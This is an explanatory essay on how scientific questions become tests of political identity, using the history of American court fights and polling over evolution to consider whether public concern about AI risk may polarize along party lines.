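# What the history of the evolution-versus-creationism fight suggests about polarization over AI risk

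## What it means for a scientific question to become a test of identity

Most scientific questions never become public disputes, or stop being disputed once scientists agree. Americans drink pasteurized milk and get medical X-rays without considering their party's position on either. But the public has kept disagreeing about evolution, climate change and, more recently, vaccines long after most scientists stopped, and people's party or religion predicts much of what they believe on these questions. A question like this has become a test of identity, meaning that a person's answer shows others which side that person is on, and new evidence does little to change it.

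Evidence settles some public disputes and not others partly because hardly anyone weighs it, even on the questions that get settled. The Yale researcher Dan Kahan points out in *On the Sources of Ordinary Science Knowledge and Extraordinary Science Ignorance* that people have to accept far more science than they could ever check. They do this by recognizing who knows what, mostly by watching people they trust. Someone who sees a best friend and a brother-in-law eat genetically modified corn chips without worrying doesn't need a report from the National Academy of Sciences. The habit works well as long as trusted people in every group agree. When they stop agreeing, two neighbors can follow the same sensible habit and reach opposite beliefs about the facts.

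People who worry about AI have a practical reason to care whether AI risk becomes a test of political identity, as climate change did. If it does, an alarming accident or test result might leave half the country unmoved, and any law that needed votes from both parties would stall. A 2023 forum post, *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, warned of this when opinion did not yet follow political lines. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), a skeptic, also compares the two issues in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, where he expects a moralizing movement like climate activism. Liberals and conservatives have since begun to diverge. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives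 went from 45% to 44%.

AI risk here means the possibility that advanced AI escapes human control or causes catastrophic harm, as distinct from harms such as lost jobs, biased decisions and online scams. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining it is either impossible or extremely costly. It reports that some experts find this implausible, while others think even human extinction is possible. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI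 researcher who had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In the lecture, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" and people who wanted to stop them could not. Klainerman calls predictions of this kind irresponsible. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, though more of them feared people using AI to do harm than AI agents acting on their own.

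### Polarization, sorting and the party gap

Polarization is a wide and stable division of opinion along lines of party, religion or another group identity. A country split evenly over whether the winter will be hard or mild is not polarized if the people on each side have nothing else in common. The groups need not be parties. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, describe a perceived split inside the AI field between an "ethics" camp, which cares about harms already happening, and a "safety" camp, which cares about loss of control. They think the two camps are largely caricatures, but worry that people will come to fit them.

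The party gap is the difference, in percentage points, between Democrats and Republicans giving the same answer to the same question. In September 2026, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, a party gap of 24 points. (That wording is broad enough to take in lost jobs as well as lost control, so it does not measure opinion on AI risk in the narrow sense.)

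Party gaps are easy to misread because of sorting, in which people with the same views gather in one party. Sorting widens the gap even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a pollster asks all 200 voters in an invented country, 100 in each party, whether some technology is dangerous.

| | Democrats saying yes | Republicans saying yes | Party gap | All voters saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 55 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 10 points | 100 of 200 |
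| After | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 60 points | 100 of 200 |

Between the two rows, 25 Republicans who think the technology is dangerous have become Democrats, and 25 Democrats who think it is safe have become Republicans. They may have switched because of taxes or abortion. Nobody has changed their opinion of the technology, and half the country still thinks it is dangerous, but the gap between the parties has grown from 10 points to 60.

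The same table would result if nobody changed party, but 25 Democrats became convinced of the danger and 25 Republicans became convinced of the opposite. Researchers can't distinguish these two histories with two ordinary polls; they have to follow the same people over time. Downey's *Polarization and partisan sorting* gives a related warning about trends that run for decades. Today's Democrats and Republicans are not the same people as those of the 1970s, because older voters have died and younger ones have chosen a party.

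Something like the invented example has happened to American politics at large. In *Once More Unto the Breach*, the political scientist Morris Fiorina (2024) shows that the shares of Americans calling themselves liberal, moderate and conservative have barely moved in about fifty years, while the makeup of the parties has changed dramatically. In 1980 the Democrats had as many conservatives as liberals, and now they have five liberals for every conservative. Fiorina calls this party sorting (a label that covers both of the histories above) and reserves "polarization" for a public whose opinions cluster at the extremes. The American Interest's *America's Polarized Public* (2013), a reply to Fiorina's earlier work, treats sorting and polarization as aspects of the same phenomenon. Much of this disagreement is about terminology, but under either definition, a growing party gap on AI risk would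 not by itself show that anyone had become more frightened or more complacent.

Opinions can also change in response to an elite cue, a visible position that a party leader or other prominent figure takes. Followers adopt the position, but people tend to forget that opponents may reject it. *Party cues in the news*, a study of climate coverage, connects Republican skepticism with a backlash against Democratic leaders, which suggests that a politician can divide the public over a finding by endorsing it.

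Issue bundling means linking one question to a package of unrelated political positions. An American's opinion on abortion is now a fair guide to their opinion on tax rates, even though neither implies the other. Fiorina argues that candidates assemble these bundles and voters gradually adopt them, though never completely. About a quarter of Republicans still say abortion should always be a woman's choice.

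### Six marks of a polarized question

Research on evolution, climate change and similar disputes repeatedly finds the six features below. They can serve as a checklist, but there is no agreed threshold for when a question counts as a test of identity.

1. **A large group gap on a question of fact.** People who agree on every fact about the climate can still divide over a fuel tax, because they want different things. A gap on whether human activity is warming the planet is odder. Kahan, in *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*, found in a national sample from 2014 that about 75% of people on the political left said it was the main cause of warming, against 22% on the right.

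2. **A gap that widens among the attentive or knowledgeable.** If ignorance were the trouble, the best informed on each side ought to be the closest together. In Kahan's data, a liberal Democrat with an average score on a test of science comprehension had close to an 80% chance of accepting human-caused warming, and a conservative Republican under 20%. One standard deviation higher on the test, the chances were 90% and 13%. Kahan blames identity-protective cognition, which means weighing evidence so as to keep the beliefs that mark membership of one's group, though researchers dispute how much it explains.

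3. **Leaders visibly on opposite sides.** Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, attributes conservatives' doubts about warming largely to what political elites say. How much news conservatives take in is perhaps the strongest predictor of those doubts. It has no influence on their rejection of evolution, so a question can divide people deeply without much help from politicians.

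4. **Issue bundling.** Kahan notes that a person's rating of the danger from global warming, added to party and ideology, improves predictions of where that person stands on abortion rights and Obamacare. No fact about the atmosphere could account for that.

5. **Contempt or social cost for holding the other view.** One voter's mistake about the climate has no effect on the climate. The same voter's break with friends and colleagues over it may, Kahan argues, be very expensive. This is reasoning about incentives more than a measurement of them, but it explains why a person might sensibly prefer the group's belief to the accurate one. Contempt can also outrun disagreement: Mason (2015) finds that sorting has strengthened political identities and left a nation that agrees on many things "but is bitterly divided nonetheless."

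6. **Different answers to "what do you believe?" and "what do scientists say?"** Asked whether human beings developed from earlier species of animals, about 80% of less religious Americans with average science comprehension say yes, and about 30% of more religious ones. Put the words "according to the theory of evolution" in front of the statement, and Kahan finds that the difference disappears.

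These marks are not equally good evidence. A large gap is the weakest, since sorting can produce one even when nobody treats the question as a sign of group identity. Sorting could also explain a gap that widens with attention, because Fiorina shows that it began earlier and has gone further among donors and activists than among people who barely follow politics. A change of answer when the wording changes is stronger evidence. It shows that more biology lessons would not close the gap, though it doesn't show that anyone is lying, since a devout person may know what biologists think and sincerely disagree. The same test gives a less clear result on climate. Kahan concludes that people of different politics mostly agree on what climate science has found, yet also cites earlier work in which opposing groups disagreed sharply about where the scientific consensus lay. The result seems to depend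 a lot on how the researcher asks the question.

### Why most questions never acquire these marks

Kahan objects to blaming the climate dispute on public ignorance or deception, because researchers keep studying only the issues that became divisive. In 2014 a national sample of 1,800 Americans rated the danger from nine things, and Kahan compared the ratings with their politics. More conservative people were less concerned about global warming (a correlation of −0.65), private gun possession (−0.55) and fracking (−0.50). For the other six (nanotechnology, food colorings, cell-phone radio waves, genetically modified food, artificial sweeteners and the magnetic fields of power lines), every correlation was within about 0.11 of zero. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 42% for politics and worry about global warming, and roughly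 1% or less for politics and worry about any of the other six.

Drummond and Fischhoff found a similar pattern in a separate study of six potentially controversial issues, according to Carnegie Mellon University's summary of their work. Beliefs about stem cell research, the big bang, evolution and climate change followed political or religious identity, and more so among better-educated people. They found little sign of this pattern for genetically modified food and nanotechnology.

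The usual explanations for polarization don't account well for the scientific questions that never became divisive. Public ignorance can't be enough to cause polarization, since about half of Americans don't know that electrons are smaller than atoms, yet Americans don't split by party over X-rays. Poor communication by scientists also seems an unlikely cause. Kahan asks whether biologists really explained pasteurization more skillfully than climate scientists explained the greenhouse effect. General hostility to science doesn't fit either, because national surveys show that support for science is high and hardly varies with politics or religiosity.

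Kahan's argument that deliberate misinformation doesn't explain polarization is less conclusive. American opponents of genetically modified food campaigned for twenty years and spent $25 million on labeling referendums that they lost in three liberal states, and fewer than half of Americans know that such food is on the shelves. But Kahan concedes that opponents of climate regulation have probably spent more, and that similar campaigns against modified food worked in Europe. So misinformation can matter a great deal, but whether it does depends on something else. Also, a question that was uncontroversial in 2014 may not remain so.

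Anyone who compares AI risk only with evolution, climate change and vaccines, which all became tests of identity, repeats the mistake Kahan describes. The comparison should also include nanotechnology. It was new and poorly understood too, and it had its own doomsday story, the "grey goo" of runaway self-copying machines that K. Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* made famous. Activists spent more than a decade trying to spread the fear and, by Kahan's account, failed. This is somewhat reassuring, though perhaps not very, because more than 75% of Americans said they knew little or nothing about nanotechnology, and a subject that hardly anyone discusses gives neither party much reason to take a side. AI no longer had that protection by September 2026, when nearly three-quarters of Americans were worried about it.

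## The fight over evolution in American schools, 1859 to 2005

Evolution took about sixty years to become a test of identity in the United States. Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, but conservative Protestants did not start lobbying for laws against teaching evolution until 1922. The historian Edward Larson, who won a Pulitzer Prize for a book on the Scopes trial, covered the years between in a 2005 talk to journalists, Pew Research Center's *The Biology Wars*. Some early objections came from scientists. The Harvard zoologist Louis Agassiz argued that an organ as complex as the eye could not have arisen through small random steps. But Darwin could explain the fossil record and the resemblances between species, which made little sense if species had been created separately, and most scientists sided with him within a dozen years.

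Christians disagreed among themselves about evolution. In Tumin's interview *“The beginning of the culture wars” with Professor Ed Larson* (2023), Larson separates common descent from natural selection, which people often confuse. Christians had little trouble with the idea that species descend from other species, because God could have guided the process. Natural selection was harder to accept, since it seemed to put random variation where a loving God's plan should be. But Asa Gray, the Harvard botanist who did much to introduce Darwin to American readers, was an orthodox Christian and thought natural selection compatible with design. Benjamin Warfield, a Princeton theologian best known for defending the inerrancy of the Bible, was willing to regard evolution as a method God might have used.

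Creationism is the belief that God created living kinds, above all humans, directly and not through evolution from earlier species. It has changed a good deal over time. *The Creationists* (1992), Ronald Numbers's history of the movement, shows that most opponents of evolution in the 1920s accepted an ancient Earth. They read the "days" of Genesis as long ages, or put a long gap before them. The belief that the Earth is only a few thousand years old, and that Noah's flood laid down the fossils, was then mainly a Seventh-day Adventist teaching. It spread among other conservative Protestants after John Whitcomb and Henry Morris published *The Genesis Flood* in 1961. A large part of the movement thus moved further from mainstream science a century after Darwin, while the evidence for evolution was getting stronger.

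### Bryan, Scopes and the press

Fundamentalism, which got its name around the First World War, was a movement of conservative Protestants who insisted on reading the Bible literally. Their opponents, often in the same denominations, were "modernists" who adapted their beliefs to current science. Larson thinks no idea divided the two camps more than human evolution. They had been arguing about Genesis from the pulpit since about 1900, and the argument reached the classroom in the 1920s because high schools had spread across the country and each camp objected to public schools teaching the other's view as fact.

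The fight over evolution has mostly stayed in high schools. As Larson told the Pew Research Center audience, virtually nobody objects when public universities teach evolution or when the government pays for evolutionary research in medicine and farming. The dispute has always been partly about who decides what children learn, which scientific evidence could not settle.

William Jennings Bryan, the best-known campaigner against evolution, was a progressive whom the Democrats nominated for president three times. He had fought for women's suffrage, bank and railroad regulation, and the breakup of monopolies. He had religious objections to Darwin, but Larson traces his fervor to social concerns. Bryan associated Darwin with social Darwinism, the doctrine that the strong deserve to win in human society, and blamed it for the militarism of the First World War and the materialism that followed.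 He also attacked eugenics, a worry that had some basis, since the textbook at issue in the Scopes trial, George Hunter's *A Civic Biology*, recommended eugenics to its teenage readers. His populist argument didn't depend on theology. He said that taxpayers fund the schools, so they and the parents should decide what teachers teach. Larson told Tumin that Bryan, a gifted politician, knew it was easier to defend children from offense than to defend a doctrine.

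In a 1925 letter that Numbers quotes, Bryan wrote that he had no objection to evolution before humans, except that conceding it would give his opponents an argument. That is an odd reason to resist a claim about animal ancestry, unless the claim had come to mark which side a person was on.

The two parties had not yet taken the sides they later would. President Calvin Coolidge and his secretary of commerce, Herbert Hoover, were Republicans who accepted evolution, and by Larson's account they greatly enjoyed defending it against Bryan and the Democrats. The important division was within the Protestant churches.

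In 1925 Tennessee became the first state to pass a clear ban on teaching human evolution in public schools. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a legal advocacy group, offered to defend any teacher willing to challenge the ban. Civic leaders in Dayton, a struggling small town, saw a chance for publicity and asked John Scopes, a first-year teacher and football coach, to volunteer. They promised him his job back and offered to pay the fine. Scopes never went to jail and spent much of the time before the trial touring the country and talking to reporters.

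The ACLU recruited scientists and theologians to testify that evolution was compatible with Christianity. Then Bryan joined the prosecution, and Clarence Darrow, the most famous defense lawyer in the country and an outspoken critic of religion, joined the defense. The judge kept the experts from testifying because he held that the only question was whether Scopes had taught evolution. Darrow called Bryan to the stand instead and asked him about Jonah and the big fish, and where Cain found a wife. Bryan would sound foolish to much of the country if he took every verse literally, but he would lose his followers if he didn't.

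The jury quickly convicted Scopes, and the judge fined him $100. In 1927 the Tennessee Supreme Court upheld the law but threw out the conviction because the jury should have set the fine. That left Scopes with no conviction to appeal to the U.S. Supreme Court. Tennessee kept its ban until 1967.

Newspapers made the town a national joke, and H. L. Mencken, the most caustic of the reporters, was calling it one before the trial opened. Yet Larson read hundreds of editorials from the day after the trial ended and found none claiming it had decided anything. Bryan died within a week, which gave the antievolution movement a martyr, and Mississippi and Arkansas soon passed bans of their own. Supporters of the Arkansas measure, which voters approved in 1928, used the mockery in their campaign. One newspaper advertisement, headed "The Bible or Atheism, Which?", conceded that Russian Bolsheviks had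 laughed at Tennessee and added, "that sort will laugh at Arkansas. Who cares?" Justice Abe Fortas quoted the advertisement in a footnote to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Epperson v. Arkansas* (1968).

Ridicule had a different effect on the mockers, who came to believe they had won. According to the Publishers Weekly review of Larson's *Summer for the Gods*, Frederick Lewis Allen's popular 1931 history *Only Yesterday* wrongly presented fundamentalism as a beaten enemy. *Inherit the Wind*, a 1955 play and 1960 film, shows the teacher in jail and the Bryan character defeated. Larson thinks the play nearly replaced the real trial in the national memory.

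It is hard to say how much harm the mockery did, because nobody was polling Americans about evolution in 1925. It can't have started the conflict, since the campaign for bans was already three years old. Larson partly blames the courtroom, where lawyers are paid to drive the parties apart. He thinks few people changed sides, but those who already leaned one way became more determined. Logos' centenary essay *On Creationism and Our Dark Politics* (2025) gives the opposite account, in which embarrassed evangelicals left politics until the late 1970s. They may have been quieter in national politics, but the new state bans and what happened to textbooks fit Larson's version better.

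Evolution nearly vanished from American high school textbooks between the late 1920s and the end of the 1940s. Some publishers had begun to cut it before the Scopes trial. In a 1982 ruling that reviewed this history, Judge William Overton found that most textbooks into the early 1960s avoided the subject and did not mention Darwin's name. Their omission of evolution probably mattered more than the bans on teaching it, which covered only a few states and were hardly ever enforced. The Cold War brought evolution back. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the National Science Foundation paid for new science courses, and a group called the Biological Sciences Curriculum Study wrote biology textbooks with evolution as a major theme. By 1982, about half of American schoolchildren used them.

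### Each ruling changed the argument

The First Amendment's Establishment Clause forbids any law "respecting an establishment of religion." It originally bound only Congress, but in 1947 the Supreme Court applied it to the states, and therefore to public schools. This gave opponents of the old bans an argument that Scopes's lawyers had not had.

Susan Epperson taught biology at Central High School in Little Rock. In 1965 her school adopted a textbook with a chapter on human origins, and teaching it seemed to require breaking Arkansas's criminal ban on teaching evolution. She sued. By the time her case reached the Supreme Court, only Arkansas and Mississippi still had such laws, and Arkansas had never prosecuted anyone under its ban. The Court struck the ban down in 1968. Justice Abe Fortas wrote for the Court that Arkansas had singled out and banned one theory solely because it conflicted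 with one religious group's reading of Genesis, which violated the government's duty to stay neutral about religion.

Justice Hugo Black agreed with the result but not the reasoning. He noted that some people consider evolution an antireligious doctrine, and asked whether a state would not be neutral if it taught neither evolution nor Genesis. Opponents of evolution soon responded to the neutrality rule by demanding that schools teach both. Tennessee passed a law giving the biblical account equal time, and a federal appeals court struck it down in 1975 for openly favoring the Bible.

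The next laws left out the Bible in favor of "creation science," the claim that scientific evidence, considered without reference to scripture, supports a sudden and recent creation. Its main promoter was Morris's Institute for Creation Research in San Diego. In 1981 Arkansas passed Act 590, which required "balanced treatment" of creation science and "evolution-science" in public schools. Overton's ruling in *McLean v. Arkansas*, printed as Education Week's *Text of the U.S. District Court's Ruling* (1982), describes how the act came about. Paul Ellwanger, a respiratory therapist in South Carolina, had drafted a model bill and sent it around the country. In his letters, he advised supporters to keep ministers out of public view and to put any personal testimony about Christ on a separate sheet. He also admitted that creation was not a scientific theory, though he thought evolution wasn't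 one either. The Arkansas senate passed the bill after a few minutes of discussion, and the house committee held a fifteen-minute hearing and heard from no scientists.

Overton found that the act had no purpose except to advance religion, which was enough to strike it down. He also considered whether creation science was science. Drawing on testimony from the philosopher Michael Ruse and others, he listed five marks of a science: it is guided by natural law, it explains things by reference to natural law, it can be tested, its conclusions are tentative, and evidence could prove it false. Creation from nothing fails because it depends on a supernatural act. Overton also rejected the "contrived dualism" of the creationists' teaching materials, which counted any weakness in evolution as evidence for Genesis, as though no third possibility existed. One of the state's witnesses, the astronomer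 Chandra Wickramasinghe, undercut the creationists' argument by testifying that comets had seeded life on Earth. He added that no rational scientist would believe the Earth was less than a million years old.

Some philosophers who rejected creationism agreed with Overton's decision but not with his argument. Larry Laudan objected in 1982 that creation science does make testable claims, such as those about the age of the Earth, and that they have failed their tests. On this view, creation science is bad science, and calling it "not science" obscures those failures. Philip Kitcher's *Living with Darwin*, which the Logos essay discusses, similarly calls creationism a failed science. Lawyers had good reason to prefer Overton's argument, because the Constitution forbids establishing a religion but doesn't forbid teaching bad science, though a parent who wondered whether the flood explained the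 fossils would have learned more from Kitcher's.

The ruling bound only part of Arkansas, but Louisiana had passed a law with the same title, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck it down by seven votes to two in *Edwards v. Aguillard* (1987). Louisiana's lawyers had defended the law as a protection for academic freedom. Justice William Brennan answered that teachers were already free to present any scientific theory, so the law gave them no extra freedom and took away their freedom to teach evolution without creation science. The law's sponsor had told a hearing that he would rather schools taught neither.

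Brennan also wrote that a legislature might validly require "scientific critiques of prevailing scientific theories," and that schools might teach a variety of scientific theories about human origins if the real aim was to improve science teaching. Opponents of evolution now needed an alternative that did not mention God and could pass as a scientific theory.

Intelligent design, the claim that an unnamed designer best explains some features of life, appeared in its current form soon afterward. Its supporters revived Agassiz's argument about complex organs and applied it to molecular machinery such as the rotating tail that propels some bacteria. They kept their coalition broad by asking members to postpone arguments about the age of the Earth. The Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank, became the movement's main base. In an internal strategy paper known as the Wedge Document, the institute's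 staff set out to "defeat scientific materialism" and its moral and political legacies, and to replace materialistic explanations with the understanding that God created nature and human beings.

In October 2004 the school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, voted 6–3 to make students aware of "gaps/problems" in Darwin's theory and of intelligent design. It drafted a statement for biology teachers to read to ninth graders. The statement called evolution a theory and "not a fact" and pointed students to a book called *Of Pandas and People*. The teachers refused to read it, so administrators read it in the classrooms themselves, adding that the teachers would not answer questions. Eleven parents sued. Judge John E. Jones III, a Republican whom George W. Bush had appointed, heard the case for six weeks in the fall of 2005 and ruled against the board that December.

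The most damaging evidence was the drafting history of *Pandas*. Barbara Forrest, a philosopher who studied the movement, testified about drafts from before and after the Supreme Court's 1987 ruling against creation science. The earlier drafts defined creation as life beginning abruptly "through an intelligent agency," with fish already having fins and scales and birds already having feathers. The later ones gave the same definition for intelligent design. Shortly after the ruling, the editors had replaced "creation" and related words with "intelligent design" in about 150 places. Jones's opinion in *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania, 2005) treats this as probably the strongest proof that intelligent design is creationism under another name.

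The board's own experts did little to help its case. Michael Behe, a biochemist and the lead witness for the defense, had written that the argument for design is more plausible to those who believe in God. Another defense expert, Steve Fuller, testified that intelligent design required changing the ground rules of science to admit the supernatural. The board members who claimed to want better science education had consulted no scientists and had ignored their own science teachers. Most of those who voted for the policy admitted that they did not know what intelligent design was. Jones concluded that intelligent design is not science and that schools may not teach it as an alternative to evolution.

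### What the defenders of evolution tried

Defenders of evolution won every one of these federal cases from 1968 on. Lawsuits stopped states from banning evolution or requiring creationism, in places where a majority might well have voted for such laws. The Dover opinion was binding only in its own district, but *Possible Road Map Seen in Dover Case* (Cavanagh, 2006) reported that legal observers expected it to guide school officials elsewhere.

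But a court can only rule on the policy in front of it. Opponents of teaching evolution learned from each defeat what to leave out next time, and they turned to disclaimers, such as the 1995 notice in Alabama's biology textbooks telling students to treat any statement about life's origins as "theory, not fact." A ruling also could not make a nervous teacher cover evolution well. And there is little sign that the court victories persuaded anyone. In 1982, about 44% of Americans told Gallup that God had created humans in their present form within the last 10,000 years or so, and the figure was about the same two decades later.

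A lawsuit can also make a local dispute more bitter, though in Dover much of the bitterness came before the lawsuit. One board member who opposed the policy testified that a colleague called her an atheist and another told her she would go to hell. Joel Leib, a plaintiff whose family had lived in the area for generations, said neighbors were afraid to talk to him because he was "on the wrong side of the fence." Dover's voters removed the policy's supporters from the board in November 2005, before Jones had ruled. That was a political success for the policy's opponents, but it doesn't show that voters had changed their minds about evolution, because they may have been objecting to the expensive lawsuit.

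Public debates came closer to an attempt at persuasion. Duane Gish, a biochemist at the Institute for Creation Research, debated biologists hundreds of times from the 1970s on, often in front of large church groups. The argument for debating him was that these audiences might never otherwise hear a biologist defend evolution, and that refusing could look like fear. Eugenie Scott, who ran the National Center for Science Education, a group that defends the teaching of evolution, argued against such debates in a 1994 essay, *Debates and the Globetrotters*. She argued that a creationist could make more false claims in forty-five minutes than an opponent could correct in an evening, a technique she named the "Gish Gallop," and that the event would suggest that scientists were divided. She thought an exchange with narrow topics and short turns could still teach an audience something.

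The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who had testified in Arkansas, said in a 1985 lecture that he could probably only tie a creationist in a debate. He thought creationists did terribly in court, because a witness can't make speeches and has to answer direct questions about what he believes. The court transcripts support his second claim. The evidence on debates is mostly anecdotal, since hardly anyone seems to have measured what audiences believed before and after.

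Refusing to take part has drawbacks too, at least when the other side controls the decision. OVID.tv's page for the documentary *Kansas vs. Darwin* recounts that the Kansas board of education held hearings on evolution in 2005 that critics considered rigged, and that mainstream scientists boycotted them. The boycott denied the board a public show of scientific controversy, but the board still adopted standards critical of evolution that November. Voters changed the board's majority the next year, and the new members restored the old approach in 2007.

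Believers had more reason to listen to religious defenders of evolution. A pastor who defends Darwin is an unexpected messenger, a speaker whose group people would expect to be opposed. Religious defenders were prominent in the court cases. The plaintiffs against the Arkansas law included the state's Methodist, Episcopal, Roman Catholic and African Methodist Episcopal bishops, and at Dover the Catholic theologian John Haught testified that intelligent design was an old argument for God's existence rather than a new scientific one. In 2004 the biologist Michael Zimmerman began collecting Christian clergy's signatures for an open letter affirming evolution, and more than 10,000 had signed by early 2006.

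These clergy made it much harder to present a case as religion against atheism. It is less clear whether they changed churchgoers' opinions. Most came from denominations that had accepted evolution long before, and a fundamentalist had little reason to defer to an Episcopal bishop, whose church had sided with the modernists since the 1920s. Southern Baptist ministers were more surprising allies, and the Arkansas plaintiffs had at least one, but there were few of them.

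Defenders of evolution have disagreed since the Dayton trial about whether to accommodate religion or attack it. The ACLU had planned to argue that evolution and Christianity were compatible, but Darrow made the trial a contest between them. Larson recounts in *Summer for the Gods* that some ACLU leaders later tried to remove Darrow from the appeal. Gould argued in 1997 that science deals with facts and religion with meaning and morals, so neither needs to intrude on the other. Richard Dawkins, the Oxford biologist, disagreed and attacked religion outright in *The God Delusion* (2006). Another biologist, Jerry Coyne, made the strategic case for Dawkins's side in a 2012 article in the journal *Evolution*. He argued that religious belief is the main cause of creationism and that less religious countries accept evolution more, so weakening religion would do more good than reassuring believers.

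Coyne's side is right that a scientist who sees a real conflict between science and religion shouldn't have to deny it. Gould's division doesn't describe the religion of people who believe in a worldwide flood, because that belief is a claim about facts. But the correlation between countries doesn't show that scientists can make a country less religious by criticizing its religion. Attacks on religion also reinforce the choice creationists want to offer, between the Bible and evolution. Morris wrote that there was no legitimate way to harmonize the two, and the Arkansas advertisement of 1928 asked voters to choose between the Bible and atheism, and they chose the Bible.

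In court, accommodation was clearly the better approach. Jones called the assumption that evolution rules out a supreme being "utterly false", and relied on scientists who had said the same in their testimony. If they had testified that evolution disproves God, they would have revived Justice Black's question about whether a public school may teach an antireligious doctrine. Outside the courts, both camps were mostly guessing, because in 2005 there was very little research on how churchgoers responded to either message.

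## What changed American opinion on evolution, 1985 to 2026

American opinion on evolution hardly moved during two decades of court fights, then began to shift a few years after the Dover ruling. Jon Miller of the University of Michigan and six colleagues traced the change in *Public Acceptance of Evolution in the United States, 1985–2020*. According to the University of Michigan's *Study: Evolution now accepted by majority of Americans* (2021), acceptance and rejection were statistically tied from 1985 to 2010. Acceptance then rose from 40% to 54% over the decade to 2019, and became the majority position in 2016.

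The data came from several series of national surveys, most of which the National Science Board, the National Science Foundation or NASA paid for. All of them asked adults whether they accepted, rejected or were unsure about the same statement: "Human beings, as we know them today, developed from earlier species of animals." In 2020, the last survey year, 52% accepted it and 36% rejected it, according to the National Center for Science Education's *Evolution accepted by a majority of Americans at last*. Two of Miller's coauthors, Eugenie Scott and Glenn Branch, come from that advocacy group, but Gallup's separate polling has moved in the same direction.

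To find out what predicted acceptance of evolution, Miller's team used a structural equation model, which estimates a chain of effects together. For instance, a college degree may raise a person's science literacy, which may in turn make acceptance more likely. The strongest factors in favor of acceptance were college science courses, a college degree and civic science literacy (knowing enough science to follow public debates about it). Religious fundamentalism was the strongest factor against. *Evolution Denial Survey* (2021), a blogger's reading of the full paper, reports that the effect of science literacy was about half as strong as that of fundamentalism. Among people with civic science literacy, 74% accepted evolution, compared with 45% of everyone else.

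The researchers measured fundamentalism with five questions, four of them about belief in a God who hears prayers, a literal reading of the Bible, churchgoing and prayer. The fifth was whether "we depend too much on science and not enough on faith." That question partly measures opinion about science, so some of the link between the scale and rejecting evolution comes from how the scale was made.

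College probably explains less of the rise than the model suggests. The share of Americans with a degree almost doubled between 1988 and 2018, but it grew gradually, and acceptance of evolution stayed flat for roughly the first twenty years. Students who take several science courses may also have accepted evolution before college. The decline of religion is another likely cause. *Evolution Denial Survey* puts evangelical Protestants at about 14% of the population, down from 25%.

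Acceptance of evolution also rose among believers, so their shrinking number can't be the whole explanation. Among people who scored highest on the fundamentalism scale, acceptance rose from 8% in 1988 to 32% in 2019, and among those who scored lowest, it rose from 78% to 91%. If people who accepted evolution had simply been leaving conservative churches, those who stayed would have become more uniformly creationist, but they became less so. However, the fundamentalists of 2019 were mostly different people from those of 1988, so the figures don't show how many people changed their minds.

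Miller has also followed a single group of about 5,000 Americans born between 1971 and 1974. The University of Michigan's *The evolving attitudes of Gen X toward evolution* describes the results over 33 years. In middle and high school, a third had no opinion on the statement about earlier species, and another 44% called it only probably true or probably false. During the fifteen years after high school, 28% concluded that it was definitely true and 27% that it was definitely false. By 2020, when the participants were in their late forties, those shares had changed only slightly, to 30% and 23%.

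So this generation mostly made up its mind in early adulthood, deciding for and against evolution in almost equal numbers, and changed little while national acceptance was rising fastest. (Totals can hide people who switched in opposite directions, and these figures cover only those who were certain.) This suggests that much of the national change came from younger Americans replacing older ones. The age differences are large enough for this, since 68% of people aged 18 to 24 in Miller's data accepted evolution, against 45% of those 55 and over. Scientific American's *Is America Evolving on Evolution?* predicted a rise for this reason, provided that younger people kept their views and passed them on.

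### How the question changes the answer

Gallup's *Majority Still Credits God for Humankind, but Not Creationism* reports that in May 2024, 37% of Americans said God created humans in their present form within the past 10,000 years. That was the lowest share since Gallup began asking in 1982, and ten points below the 1999 peak. Another 34% said humans evolved with God's guidance, and 24% said they evolved without God, nearly three times the 1999 share. In July 2026, Research Co. (2026) found that 39% of Americans thought God had definitely or probably created humans within the last 10,000 years, and 47% thought humans had evolved.

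The Pew Research Center got a very different result from Gallup's at almost the same time. Of the 36,908 adults it surveyed between July 2023 and March 2024, only 17% said humans had always existed in their present form, as Branch reports in *Vast majority of Americans accept human evolution, new survey finds*. Even among evangelical Protestants, the figure was 26%. In the whole sample, 47% said humans had evolved through a process that God or a higher power "guided or allowed," and 33% said humans had evolved but God had no role in it.

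| Source | Date | What a person rejecting evolution had to say | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Center for Science Education, on Miller's surveys | 2020 | It is false that humans developed from earlier species | 36% |
| Branch, on Pew's survey | 2023–24 | Humans have existed in their present form since the beginning of time | 17% |
| Gallup | 2024 | God created humans in their present form within the last 10,000 years | 37% |
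| Research Co. | 2026 | God definitely or probably did so | 39% |

Creationism appeared to halve and then double between these polls because their questions were worded differently. *How highly religious Americans view evolution depends on how they're asked* (Funk, 2019) describes an earlier Pew experiment that shows how much wording matters. Pew randomly assigned the people in one survey to one of two versions of the question. In the first version, they had to say whether humans had evolved or had always existed in their present form, and only those who chose evolution were then asked about God's part in it. The second version offered all the possibilities at once, including evolution with God's help.

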